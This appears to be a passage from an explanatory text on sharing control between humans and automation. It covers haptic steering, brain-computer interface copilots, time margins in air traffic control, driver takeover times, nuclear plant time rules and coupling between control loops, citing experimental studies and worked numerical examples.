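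A *safety filter* intervenes only when there is danger. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) tested one with 20 people who flew a simulated lunar lander in open space, past moving obstacles and through a narrow gap. The filter significantly raised their success rate. It has no information about where the pilot wants to go, and on its own it would keep the lander hovering.

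If the lander is too close to an obstacle, the automation's command replaces the pilot's. Otherwise, the pilot's command goes through unchanged if it points broadly the same way as the automation's (mathematically, if their inner product is zero or more). If it doesn't, the thrusters receive no command.

This rule handles the car and the obstacle badly. The driver and the automation choose opposite directions, so the computer would block the driver's command and the car would go straight on until it came too close, when the automation would steer it right. The car would miss the obstacle if the threshold left enough room, but the computer would have blocked a good choice by the driver. A filter that predicted where the driver's command would lead could allow the 10° left turn. It would need a reliable model of the car and its surroundings, whereas the lander's filter measured danger mainly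 by distance.

Automatic emergency braking works in a similar way. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses it in a written debate between Abbink, who defends haptic shared control, and de Winter, who defends traded control. Abbink calls such braking "envelope protection" and says it engages only at the last possible moment, for example when less than 0.8 seconds remain before a collision. Drivers don't plan around it, so it hardly changes how they drive. But it overrides the driver completely in that last moment, so an average share of control over a whole trip would be a poor measure of authority.

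The automation can also try to infer which way the driver intends to go and then help. Suppose it starts by treating left and right as equally likely, and a driver who intends to pass on the left is nine times as likely to steer 10° left as one who intends to pass on the right. When the driver steers 10° left, the probability of "left" rises to 90 per cent. If the automation then steers left too, both commands steer the car to the same side of the obstacle, and averaging them is safe.

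*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a method that assigns a probability to every possible goal and chooses help that takes all of them into account. For example, a robot arm can start moving towards two cups before it is clear which one the user wants. The more obvious method, predicting one goal and acting on it, fails when the prediction is wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), compared the two methods by measuring the time and joystick input each participant needed to grasp objects with each. In the 2017 experiments, the method that considers every goal did better than the single-goal method on every objective measure in two remote-control tasks.

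People's preferences were less clear. In the harder task, which involved eating, users significantly preferred the newer method, but they varied greatly in how much help they wanted. Some would evidently rather do more of the work themselves, even when help makes the task faster and easier. Inferring what a user intends also takes time and can be wrong. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres in under a second and a half, which leaves little time to collect evidence of the driver's intent.

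### Two agents on one steering wheel

Under *haptic shared control*, the human and a motor both apply force to the same steering wheel or stick, so each can sense the other's force. Wang and colleagues call this direct shared control, because the angle of the steering wheel remains the input to the car. In indirect shared control, a computer reads the angle of the driver's steering wheel, combines it with its own command and turns the front wheels to the result. If the driver and computer disagree, as in the obstacle case, a driver with indirect control could be holding the steering wheel at 10° left while the car goes straight. With haptic control, the motor would keep the steering wheel near the centre, and the driver would feel its resistance.

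The motor usually acts like a spring attached to the angle that the automation has chosen. The further the wheel is from that angle, the harder the motor pulls. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms in the same way, with a stiffness that changes as the driver tenses or relaxes. If the driver aims for $\theta_h$ with stiffness $K_h$ and the automation for $\theta_a$ with stiffness $K_a$, and the forces from the road are negligible, the wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

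$$\theta = \frac{K_h\,\theta_h + K_a\,\theta_a}{K_h + K_a}.$$

This is the blending rule with $\alpha = K_a/(K_h + K_a)$, so whichever of the driver and the motor is stiffer has more influence. With equal stiffness and the same two commands, the wheel still points straight at the obstacle. But a driver who tenses both arms until they are nine times as stiff as the motor turns the wheel 8° left, which is enough to pass. The driver can also aim further left, as with ordinary blending. Drivers do both without thinking about weights, and can do so mid-manoeuvre.

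The designer has to choose how stiff a spring the motor should imitate. A weak spring lets wind and sloping roads push the car off line, and a very stiff one is hard for the driver to overpower. Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, set the stiffness at 1.2 newton-metres per radian and capped the torque at 0.82 newton-metres. On a wheel 35 centimetres across, the cap is about the pull of a half-litre bottle of water hanging from the rim. Any healthy adult can overcome that, so the driver can override the motor as long as they notice the need to.

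Stiffness can also change during the drive. In Izadi and Ghasemi's simulations, the motor softened to give control to the driver and stiffened when the driver's steering was too weak to avoid an obstacle. Stiffening improves safety if the automation is correct about the obstacle, but it makes the automation's errors harder to override. The simulations used a mathematical model of a driver, so they don't show how people would react to a wheel that suddenly resists them. Owan and colleagues instead used stiffness to convey the automation's confidence. Their hand controller pulled towards the automation's path with a stiffness that rose from 10 to 75 newtons per metre as confidence increased, so the operator could feel when to trust the automation less.

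### What early steering experiments found

Griffiths and Gillespie tested their motorised wheel with 11 people in a simulator. Each person drove six five-minute trials at a fixed 15 miles an hour, three with the motor's help and three without, and tried to stay on the centre line. There were 30 obstacles on that line. The automation couldn't detect them and always steered back towards the centre, so without a driver the car would have hit every one.

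In the plain driving trials, help from the motor reduced the average distance from the line by 30 per cent on the stretches between obstacles. But drivers hit 2.8 per cent of obstacles instead of 0.57 per cent, or about nine hits instead of two across all 11 drivers. When the screen stayed dark except for one-second glimpses that drivers requested, those with the motor's help asked for 29 per cent fewer glimpses but hit 6.4 per cent of obstacles instead of 1.8 per cent. In a third pair of trials, drivers also had to say which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. They answered 18 milliseconds faster with the motor's help, and the rise in collisions was not statistically significant.

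The drivers overruled the motor at the great majority of obstacles, which supports the claim that a light spring leaves them in charge. But the hits show that even a weak push in the wrong direction can lead to a collision. With only 11 drivers and so few hits, the size of the added risk is uncertain.

A 2012 study by Mulder, Abbink and Boer, which de Winter and colleagues describe, compared haptic shared control with manual steering on a road with mild curves. Drivers strayed less from the lane centre with the motor's help than without it. Driver and motor together also did better than the motor alone, although it kept the car on the road when drivers took their hands off the wheel. The study didn't compare haptic shared control with traded control. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) adds that drivers moved the wheel less while driving more safely. It also reports a 2011 experiment in which drivers had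 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2 per cent of cases with properly working haptic control and 21.2 per cent with manual steering.

De Winter finds such gains unimpressive. He cites an experiment on a narrow road in which the motor's help reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers with this help also drove faster, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which may cancel some of the benefit. He adds that automation keeps a car in its lane better than people do, so a designer who cared only about lane-keeping would leave the human out. Abbink accepts that the gains in routine driving are small, but argues that the main purpose of haptic control is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors.

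### Conflict and automation failure

Abbink's argument depends on what happens when the automation fails, and he relies on a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while those who had left the steering to the automation all drove off the road. De Winter accepts that inattention is a critical weakness of traded control but doubts that drivers always know whether a haptic system is working. When the driver's steering matches the automation's, the motor applies little or no force, which feels the same as a motor that has switched itself off.

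The more recent *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested automation that keeps working but steers the wrong way. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. They controlled only the steering of a car that drove at 50 kilometres an hour and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. Each participant drove four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. In traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres, and took it back gradually after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. At some point in every trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the motorcycle.

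Drivers reacted sooner with haptic control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Their peak force was also lower, and the car kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The time-to-collision result is the weakest of the three (p = 0.03) and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the researchers' eight comparisons. The driver's and the motor's torques conflicted about equally in both modes, although the researchers had expected less conflict with haptic control.

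How the researchers measured reactions may explain part of the advantage. With haptic control, they timed the first opposing torque, and with traded control, they timed the moment when the driver gained authority. Participants had also been told that the automation might cause collisions, and every trial included a failure, so they were probably more alert than a driver would be after many uneventful commutes. The traded version had no warning sounds or takeover requests, unlike more advanced designs. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary.

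The researchers also asked participants to rate each drive. The more the torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. But drivers who reacted later reported having more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so a driver's feeling of control is a poor substitute for measuring it. Perhaps people who felt in control saw no need to act early.

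The driver and the automation can conflict even when nothing has failed. De Winter gives the example of an automated system that starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in the lane. The two then push against each other, though neither is wrong. He expects annoyed drivers to switch such systems off, and cites a survey in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control. Predicting drivers' intentions better would reduce these conflicts, but he argues that it can't remove them all.

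The crossover model suggests another danger, this one in blending by computer. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half and the automation is momentarily contributing nothing, so the car makes only half of each correction. The driver learns to turn the wheel twice as far, which restores the usual crossover frequency of 3 radians per second. If the blending then stops without warning, the same movements have double the effect, and the crossover frequency rises to 6. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the phase margin falls from 38° to −13°, and the car swings more and more widely until the driver adjusts. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that automation should reduce its share gradually.

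De Winter and colleagues end the debate with some agreement, concluding that traded control does better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. They don't settle whether long-term use of haptic guidance would erode drivers' skill less than traded control does.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A *brain-computer interface* turns brain signals into commands, such as moving a cursor or a robotic arm. It can help people with paralysis, but the commands are much less precise than those from a hand on a wheel. Blending has a longer history in this field. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) combined a user's brain signals with a robot's vision to improve grasping.

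In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes, which need no surgery but pick up weak signals. An AI "copilot" shared control with the user. In a cursor task, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate with the copilot as without it. With the copilot, the participant also used a robotic arm to move randomly chosen blocks to randomly chosen places, which they couldn't do without it. The task involved four blocks, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

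The improvement is large, but it comes from a single participant with paralysis, and a hit rate doesn't separate the person's contribution from the copilot's. Choosing targets at random helps separate them. With eight possible targets, a copilot that didn't use the user's signals would choose the right one only one time in eight. Any success beyond that would have to come from the user's signals, as long as the copilot had no information about which target was correct. A stricter test would let users switch targets halfway and measure how quickly the copilot followed.

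The way the commands combine also affects how users feel. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) report in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* that switching between the user's commands and the robot's tends to frustrate users and weaken their sense of causing the movement. They instead built a system that shares control continuously.

Other designs require less information from the brain signal. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (2026) describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which users can either control a robot's movements directly or only specify a goal and leave the movements to the robot. Giving the robot more autonomy reduced users' workload while preserving accuracy. However, a user who only specifies the goal no longer shares control of the robot's movements and instead supervises them.

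## Event horizons and the time left to act

A user who gives a robot arm a goal and lets it choose the movements can still stop the arm when it reaches for the wrong cup, if they notice soon enough. How soon they notice depends partly on their *event horizon*, which is how far ahead in a process they can make out coming events. A driver travelling at 72 kilometres an hour in fog who can see 50 metres of road ahead has an event horizon of 2.5 seconds.

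The same subject can have different horizons for different events. A conflict tool that projects flight plans 20 minutes ahead can mark two routes that will cross in 15 minutes, but it gives no warning that a pilot is about to turn by mistake. A controller who knows that pilots ask to fly around thunderstorms may expect a turn that the tool can't predict.

Researchers who work with the Joint Control Framework don't use "event horizon" consistently. The 2024 comparison of air, vessel and train traffic mentions it in passing to refer to the coming events that an operator has to keep up with, which fits the definition above. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly. The assistant in that paper gives officers an event horizon with "a latest valid time for a decision to be made", so the term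 includes a deadline. In the imaginary system that consulted a controller about flight SAS123, "horizon" means the earliest moment at which the automation may raise a problem.

The deadline for acting is separate from the event horizon, and it depends on the process and on the action the subject chooses. Suppose a ship's crew see on the chart that their course will reach shallow water in 30 minutes, and the ship needs 5 minutes to turn away. They have 25 minutes to start the turn. The event horizon depends on what the crew know and can see, so a better chart might have extended it to an hour, but the ship would still need 5 minutes to turn away.

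### The time margin

A subject who sees a problem coming has to do several things before the deadline. The *time margin* is what remains after all of them:

$$M = T - (t_p + t_d + t_a + t_r).$$

Here $T$ is the time until the unwanted event. The subject needs $t_p$ to perceive the problem, $t_d$ to decide and $t_a$ to act, and the process then needs $t_r$ to respond. If $M$ is negative, the subject will be too late.

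The event horizon limits $T$, because nobody can start on a problem before it is visible to them. If the horizon is shorter than the sum of the four times, even a perfectly attentive subject will fail. The drone operator in the earlier example took 3 minutes and 23 seconds to find and solve the conflicts between two delivery services. In live traffic, a display that predicted conflicts two minutes ahead would not give an operator working at that pace enough time to solve them.

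Lundberg and colleagues first imagined the operator doing this in live traffic, then moved it to before take-off. They argue that a system designed for acting as late as possible leaves the operator fewer options and less time to reconsider what kind of situation it is. The air traffic controllers in their workshop discussed a harder case, an ambulance helicopter that approaches low over the city and may not land where everyone expects. They asked whether a human operator would have time to react, and concluded that the task must be automated or delegated if not.

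### Two aircraft and a telephone call

Suppose two aircraft are 60 nautical miles apart at the same height, flying straight towards each other at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or a mile every four seconds. They will lose the required 5-mile separation after closing 55 miles, which takes 220 seconds.

The controller needs 20 seconds to notice the pair and check their heights, 40 to decide on a turn, and 20 to give the instruction and hear the pilot read it back. The turn is 30 degrees, and the pilot must have the instruction about 80 seconds before the deadline, because the aircraft has to come round and then move far enough sideways. These times are invented, except that the last one follows roughly from the geometry. They add up to 160 seconds, so

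$$M = 220 - (20 + 40 + 20 + 80) = 60 \text{ seconds.}$$

If the controller starts at once, the aircraft will pass about 9 miles apart, but starting a minute later reduces that to 5 miles, which leaves no margin.

Now suppose the controller takes a 90-second phone call just as the conflict becomes visible. Only 130 seconds remain, so the margin is −30 seconds. The controller still has full authority over both aircraft, but the same turn will now make them pass only about 3 miles apart.

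The controller might instead tell the pilot to descend. At 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft loses 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, and the pilot needs perhaps 15 seconds to begin. If perceiving, deciding and speaking still take 80 seconds, the total is 125 seconds, which leaves a margin of 5 seconds. The table shows the conflict from the start of the call.

| Seconds | Miles apart | What happens | Who can still act |
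|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | The call begins | The controller, with a turn or a descent |
| 60 | 45 | Last moment to start work on a turn | The controller, by ending the call now |
| 90 | 37.5 | The call ends | The controller, with a descent only |
| 95 | 36.25 | Last moment to start work on a descent | A colleague who already understands the conflict |
| 140 | 25 | Last moment to finish instructing a turn | The same colleague, with a descent only |
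| 175 | 16.25 | Last moment to finish instructing a descent | Nobody, with an instruction to one aircraft |
| 205 | 8.75 | The cockpit collision-avoidance systems tell the pilots to climb or descend | The pilots, to prevent a collision |
| 220 | 5 | The aircraft lose their separation | The pilots, to prevent a collision |

From 95 seconds on, this controller can't start from scratch and succeed. A colleague at the next desk who has been watching the pair can still succeed, because they have already noticed the problem and decided what to do, which takes 60 seconds. That colleague could also have taken the call, so that the controller kept the whole margin.

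The time a person needs varies from one conflict to the next. If it is normally distributed with a mean of 160 seconds and a standard deviation of 40 seconds, it will exceed 220 seconds in about one conflict in fifteen, even without a telephone call. A margin that is comfortable on average can therefore be too small when failures must be rare.

The time a process needs to respond can also be hard to know. In Praetorius and colleagues' study, four experienced vessel traffic officers tried the assistant in a simulator, where a researcher triggered its messages remotely. It gave them the option of sending information to ships as text. All four preferred the radio for urgent matters because they can hear whether the crew has understood. One pointed out that the wrong person on board might press "acknowledge". An officer who believes that a ship has received a warning may then wait for a turn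 that the bridge crew isn't planning to make.

A message meant to save time can also take time away from other work. One of the four officers was dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor when the assistant told them they hadn't looked at another area for 20 minutes. The officers wanted the assistant to take account of what they were already doing. The scenarios had more events than a normal shift, and two of the officers didn't know the area, so messages would probably interrupt other work less often in practice than they did in the study.

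### Why longer predictions are less certain

Air traffic control uses separate alerts for different time ranges. *Medium-term conflict detection* typically predicts conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, using flight plans and wind forecasts. The *short-term conflict alert* covers about the next two minutes and relies mainly on each aircraft's current radar track. In the telephone example, it would sound at about 100 seconds, too late for a controller who hadn't started thinking about the pair of aircraft.

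A small error in predicted speed grows into a large error in predicted position. Suppose aircraft A flies north and B flies east at equal speeds, and a tool predicts that they will pass 6 miles apart. If B's tailwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, B will be a third of a mile ahead of its predicted position after two minutes and 3.3 miles ahead after 20. Because the tracks cross at a right angle, this changes the passing distance by about 0.24 miles after two minutes and 2.4 miles after 20. The aircraft could therefore pass 3.6 or 8.4 miles apart at 20 minutes, depending on the direction of the error.

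If such wind errors are typical (a standard deviation of 10 knots), the chance that the pair will actually pass less than 5 miles apart is about one in three when the tool predicts 20 minutes ahead, about one in seven at 8 minutes, and practically zero at 2 minutes. Conversely, when the tool predicts 20 minutes ahead that a pair will pass 4 miles apart, there is about a one in three chance that the pair would never come into conflict.

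Designers could set the tool to mark every pair of aircraft that might conflict, and the controller would then spend time on many that won't. They could instead make it wait for a better prediction, which leaves less time to act. The short-term alert doesn't have to predict as far ahead, but it may not account for a turn the pilot is due to make in a minute. It can therefore sound for two aircraft that are about to diverge and miss two that are about to turn towards each other.

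Wind is only one source of error. Aircraft that climb or descend are harder to predict than those in level flight, because their rate of climb or descent depends on weight and engine settings that the tool may not have. Routes can also change during a flight. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) asked controllers to try an assistant that offered to take over one aircraft and solve its conflicts with three others. The controllers saw limited value in this because the pilot of any of these aircraft might request a new route at any moment and invalidate the solution.

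The controllers preferred an assistant that watched for something simpler. It may take 30 minutes before a flight from Norway to Poland has a clear path past a restricted area and can take its most direct route. The assistant would monitor the flight during that time and report when the direct route was free of restricted areas. The controller would then need about 10 seconds to check that route for conflicts with other aircraft. The controllers trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but wanted to check for other aircraft themselves. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have trusted the existing tool for restricted areas more, or been more cautious about conflicts because they affect safety.

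### Choosing when to ask, and how long to wait

Before the automation turns SAS123 towards the sector border, it has to query the controller early enough for them to consider the turn. Its designers set a minimum time for this and count back from the last moment at which the turn would still work to get the latest time for the query. They also limit how early the query can come, because the conflict may never develop. Between those limits, the automation looks for a moment when the controller isn't too busy. If it finds none, it turns the aircraft the other way without consulting the controller, which is just as safe but makes the flight longer.

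The en-route assistant put a timer on every question and took a default action if the controller didn't answer in time. Such a timer can shift control from the controller to the designer without changing anyone's authority. A controller who needs 10 seconds to check a route has a real choice if the timer allows 30, but if other work takes up the first 25 seconds, the system will usually take the designer's default action. One way to tell who directs such a system is to compare the timer with the time operators need on a busy day.

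Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, calculate how long a machine can safely wait for a person. They simulate an unmanned aircraft, flown by a pilot on the ground, that meets another aircraft. The pilot's commands arrive late because a round trip over the radio link can take from 0.2 to 10 seconds. The unmanned aircraft can also avoid the other one by itself.

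For each combination of distance, height, speed and heading, the researchers let the other aircraft turn or change speed at random and calculate how long it would take to come too close. They then average these times, weighted by their probabilities. Most of the averages are between 5 and 10 seconds, and the full range is 1 to 40 seconds. They are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on than when one overtakes the other. At a distance of 1,500 metres and a closing speed of 210 metres a second, the two would meet in about seven seconds, which leaves little time for the human and the automation to share.

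A wait based on an average can be dangerously long if the other aircraft does something unlikely. As a safeguard, the unmanned aircraft stops waiting if it has less than 4 seconds left to wait, or if a direct projection shows that the two aircraft will soon be too close. If the pilot's command then arrives and is no longer safe, the computer looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, which may have to be sharper. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and then for any safe manoeuvre.

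In 10,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft received about 16 per cent more pilot commands than a version that handed control to the onboard system whenever no command was available. None of the encounters led to a near mid-air collision. The comparison version never waited, so almost any waiting would have let more commands through. The pilots were also simulated, and real pilots might hesitate longer when they know the aircraft will act without them.

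### Four modes of control

People decide differently when they have less time, so the time needed to decide is not the fixed number assumed so far. Erik Hollnagel's *contextual control model*, published in the 1990s, describes four modes of control. A person's mode depends largely on how much time they think they have and how far ahead they are looking.

In *scrambled* control, a panicked operator chooses the next action almost at random, with hardly any thought between seeing and acting. An air traffic controller who suddenly sees several conflicts might call whichever aircraft catches their eye, then repeat an instruction that has already failed.

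In *opportunistic* control, the person plans very little and reacts to whatever stands out, such as an aircraft's flashing label. The action may be sensible for that aircraft but turn it towards another.

In *tactical* control, the person follows a known procedure and looks a few steps ahead. The controller in the earlier crossing example worked this way, turning one aircraft behind the other and then watching until it could return to its route.

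In *strategic* control, the person looks further ahead and considers wider goals. A controller might slow a stream of arrivals ten minutes early so that conflicts near the airport never form.

The controller with 60 seconds to spare has time for tactical control. After the telephone call, the same controller will probably take the first solution that comes to mind. With no time to compare options, the controller may choose a turn, which would not work, instead of a descent, which would. A hurried choice may also create a new conflict, which takes up time and leaves less for the next choice. A controller can break this cycle by gaining time, for example by sending an aircraft into a holding pattern. Lundberg and colleagues similarly say in their en-route study that controllers have to organise the traffic so that their own work stays manageable.

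The model uses the time a person believes they have, which may be longer or shorter than the time they actually have. Praetorius and colleagues describe a 2009 case in which the chemical tanker *Maria M* was approaching Gothenburg. At 22:06, a vessel traffic officer marked a radar track that was moving oddly and, because it had no transponder data, took it for a fishing boat. About 30 minutes later, the tanker's crew reported that they had run aground, outside the officer's area. The investigators found several causes, including poor teamwork on the bridge, but also concluded that the officer should have reacted to the information available. The officer had probably had time to call the ship, but saw no reason to hurry for what seemed to be a fishing boat.

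Experience also weakens the link between time and mode. A pilot who has practised the response to a collision warning can carry it out correctly within seconds, which is tactical control. Someone who has never seen the problem before may not know what to do even with ten minutes left. Hollnagel's model helps describe such differences, but it doesn't predict at how many seconds a given person will slip from one mode to another. An observer also has to infer the mode from the person's actions, so using the mode to explain a poor action risks circular reasoning.

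### How long drivers need to take over

Driving researchers have measured how long people take to respond when automation hands back control. In a typical experiment, the driver of a simulated automated car reads or plays a game until the car issues a takeover request. The researchers measure the time from the request to the driver's first movement of the steering wheel or pedals. This *takeover time* is long enough for drivers to perceive the request and begin to act, but they may not yet understand much about the situation.

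Hollnagel and colleagues' model of driving explains why the two can differ. It describes a driver and car as running four control loops. *Tracking* keeps the car in its lane and at its distance from the car ahead, with corrections that take less than a second and need no conscious attention. *Regulating* covers manoeuvres that last between a second and a minute, such as overtaking. *Monitoring* follows traffic, hazards and the state of the car over ten minutes or more, and *targeting* sets the destination and how to get there. These loops all run at the same time, unlike the modes of the contextual control model, which describe how well someone is choosing. Hollnagel and colleagues say that effective control requires all four. A driver who has just put their hands back on the wheel can track the lane almost immediately, but may not know what is in the next lane.

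In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle on a motorway. Drivers given 5 seconds decided more quickly, but their reactions were generally worse. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 67 metres in the extra 2 seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control of a simulated car on a motorway when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were not reading and 6.1 seconds when they were, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for this whole range, because a system built around the median would give half its users too little time.

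Some of those long times must reflect choice, since drivers who aren't in a hurry can finish a sentence first. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, supports this, finding shorter average takeover times in more urgent situations. Times were also shorter when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the experiment and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were longer when drivers held a phone or tablet or did a visual task.

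Takeover time therefore varies with the warning drivers get, so a designer can't treat it as a constant to subtract from the time available. Drivers who respond within 2 seconds of a 5-second warning may do so only because they have to, which doesn't show that 2 seconds is enough to take over well. Most participants in these studies also know that a request will come, and few have spent months in a car without having to take over.

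Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated how fast each was going relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch, so someone who also has to steer, or who has just looked up from a book, may need longer.

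Drivers also need time to regain stable steering after the automation switches off, around 35 to 40 seconds in the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014).

Suppose a car gives 7 seconds' warning of a stationary lorry. The driver takes the wheel after 2 seconds, and the remaining 5 are enough to swerve but may not be enough to check whether a faster car is approaching in the next lane. A researcher who records only whether the driver avoided the lorry would count this as a successful takeover, regardless of what was in that lane. Braking needs less knowledge of the surroundings than changing lanes, so a car that warns late should at least make braking the easy choice.

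Designers can also shorten the recovery by keeping the driver's hands on the wheel throughout, as haptic shared control does. Another solution is for the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't take over. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after a request before the car begins to stop. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed that deadline, leaving a slow car in a traffic lane, which is dangerous but usually less so than a car that nobody is steering.

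### Time rules in nuclear power plants

Nuclear industry rules require designers to provide a minimum time in which the plant needs no operator action, rather than relying on measured operator response times to be short enough.

Under the 30-minute rule in the German nuclear safety standard KTA 3501, the automatic protection system must be able to handle a design-basis accident (one that the plant has to be built to withstand) without manual protective action in the first 30 minutes. In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives criteria for how much time designers should allow before they rely on a safety-related manual action, with separate allowances for working out what has happened and for operating the controls. If the plant can't wait that long, the action has to be automatic. Some newer reactors give operators much more time. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to keep its core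 cool for 72 hours after a design-basis accident with no operator action.

Such rules make $T$ long enough for a generous $t_p$ and $t_d$. They assume that a crew facing dozens of alarms will be slow to understand the situation, even if every member could press the right button in a second. They don't depend on an average response time, so they also protect against an unusually slow crew. A car can't follow the same principle as easily, because it would need to handle every hazard alone until its driver recovered.

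Operators who are guaranteed half an hour may still act sooner. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water the reactor was losing through a stuck valve. A misleading instrument reading made the operators believe the system held too much water, and within five minutes they cut back the flow. Part of the core later melted. The operators had the authority and the time to leave the pumps running, and would have done better to use that time to find out where the water was going.

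## Coupling between processes

*Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one process alters another. It can be physical, as when a controller turns one aircraft into the path of a second. It can also occur between control loops, when one loop sets the goals of another. An operator who looks after two unconnected processes couples them through their own attention. In the earlier example, the 90-second telephone call was unrelated to the two converging aircraft, but it used up the controller's time margin for separating them.

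### Coupling between object processes

Suppose trains arrive at a platform every 5 minutes and each occupies it for 3. If one train is 7 minutes late, the next waits for it and is 5 minutes late, the third is 3 minutes late, and the fourth is 1 minute late. The fifth is on time. If trains arrive every 4 minutes instead, the same initial delay makes seven trains late, and the total delay rises from 16 minutes to 28. Spare time between trains limits the coupling, and a busier timetable has less of it.

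A dispatcher can send a train to another platform, but this may delay a train that was due there. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, point out that in a densely used railway network, rescheduling one train can affect the whole flow of traffic, both immediately and later. The dispatcher therefore has to judge a solution by its effects on other trains as well as on the one that had the problem.

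Coupling can also move a deadline. Power grid operators work with a "last time to decide", which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically 10 minutes after an alarm, and the operator can relieve it by changing the output of some generators, which takes 6 minutes. The operator has 4 minutes to decide. Three minutes after the alarm, a neighbouring line fails and its load moves to the first line, which will now disconnect 5 minutes after the alarm. The last time to decide is now a minute before the alarm, so an operator who still had a minute left is too late for that action.

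### Nested control loops

The driving model with loops for tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting is an early form of what Hollnagel called the *extended control model*. Each of its nested loops supplies goals to the one below it, and feedback usually returns to the loop above.

Suppose a driver has 60 kilometres to go and 45 minutes to get there, an average of 80 kilometres an hour. A traffic jam then delays the driver by 10 minutes. To arrive at the same time, the driver must now average 103 kilometres an hour over the remaining 35 minutes. The targeting loop's goal hasn't changed, but the regulating loop has a higher target speed, and the driver starts to overtake. The tracking loop changes too, because a gap of 44 metres to the car in front is 2 seconds at the old speed and about 1.5 at the new one, so a driver who keeps the usual distance has less time to brake.

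Disturbances also travel upwards. Hollnagel and colleagues describe an active safety system that intervenes at the tracking level and so affects regulating and, in a severe case, monitoring. If automatic braking engages while a driver is pulling out to overtake, the driver may have to abandon the manoeuvre and then reconsider whether the arrival time is realistic.

Hollnagel and colleagues argue that drivers routinely pursue several goals at once, such as holding the lane, overtaking and monitoring the fuel. They therefore object to older models of driving, in which control operates at one level at a time and switches between levels.

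In their table of the four loops from the early 2000s, tracking is the most automated and targeting and monitoring are the least. Navigation software has since taken over much of the route planning. When dispatch software sets a delivery driver's route and arrival times, the driver still tracks and regulates, but towards goals set outside the car.

The model is qualitative, so it explains how a disturbance can spread but doesn't predict how far. Hollnagel and colleagues suggest adding numerical models for particular loops. Control engineers have a rule of thumb that in nested loops, the inner loop should settle well before the outer one gives it a new goal. If an air traffic controller gave an aircraft a new heading every ten seconds, the aircraft would rarely finish a turn, and the controller couldn't tell from the radar what any one instruction had achieved.

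### Coupling through one operator's attention

Some small Swedish airports have no controller on site. A controller in a remote tower centre watches them through cameras and may be responsible for two airports at once. Aircraft at one airport have no physical effect on aircraft at the other. But Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues explain in *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design* that a controller who is busy with complicated traffic at one airport may tell an aircraft arriving at the other to circle until the workload eases. Traffic at the first airport then delays a flight at the second.

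A controller can manage two airports with little trouble as long as only one has traffic. When both do, the controller has to switch between two sets of displays and remember which airport each aircraft belongs to. The radio is also a bottleneck, because the controller can't speak to one pilot while speaking to another or listening to a read-back.

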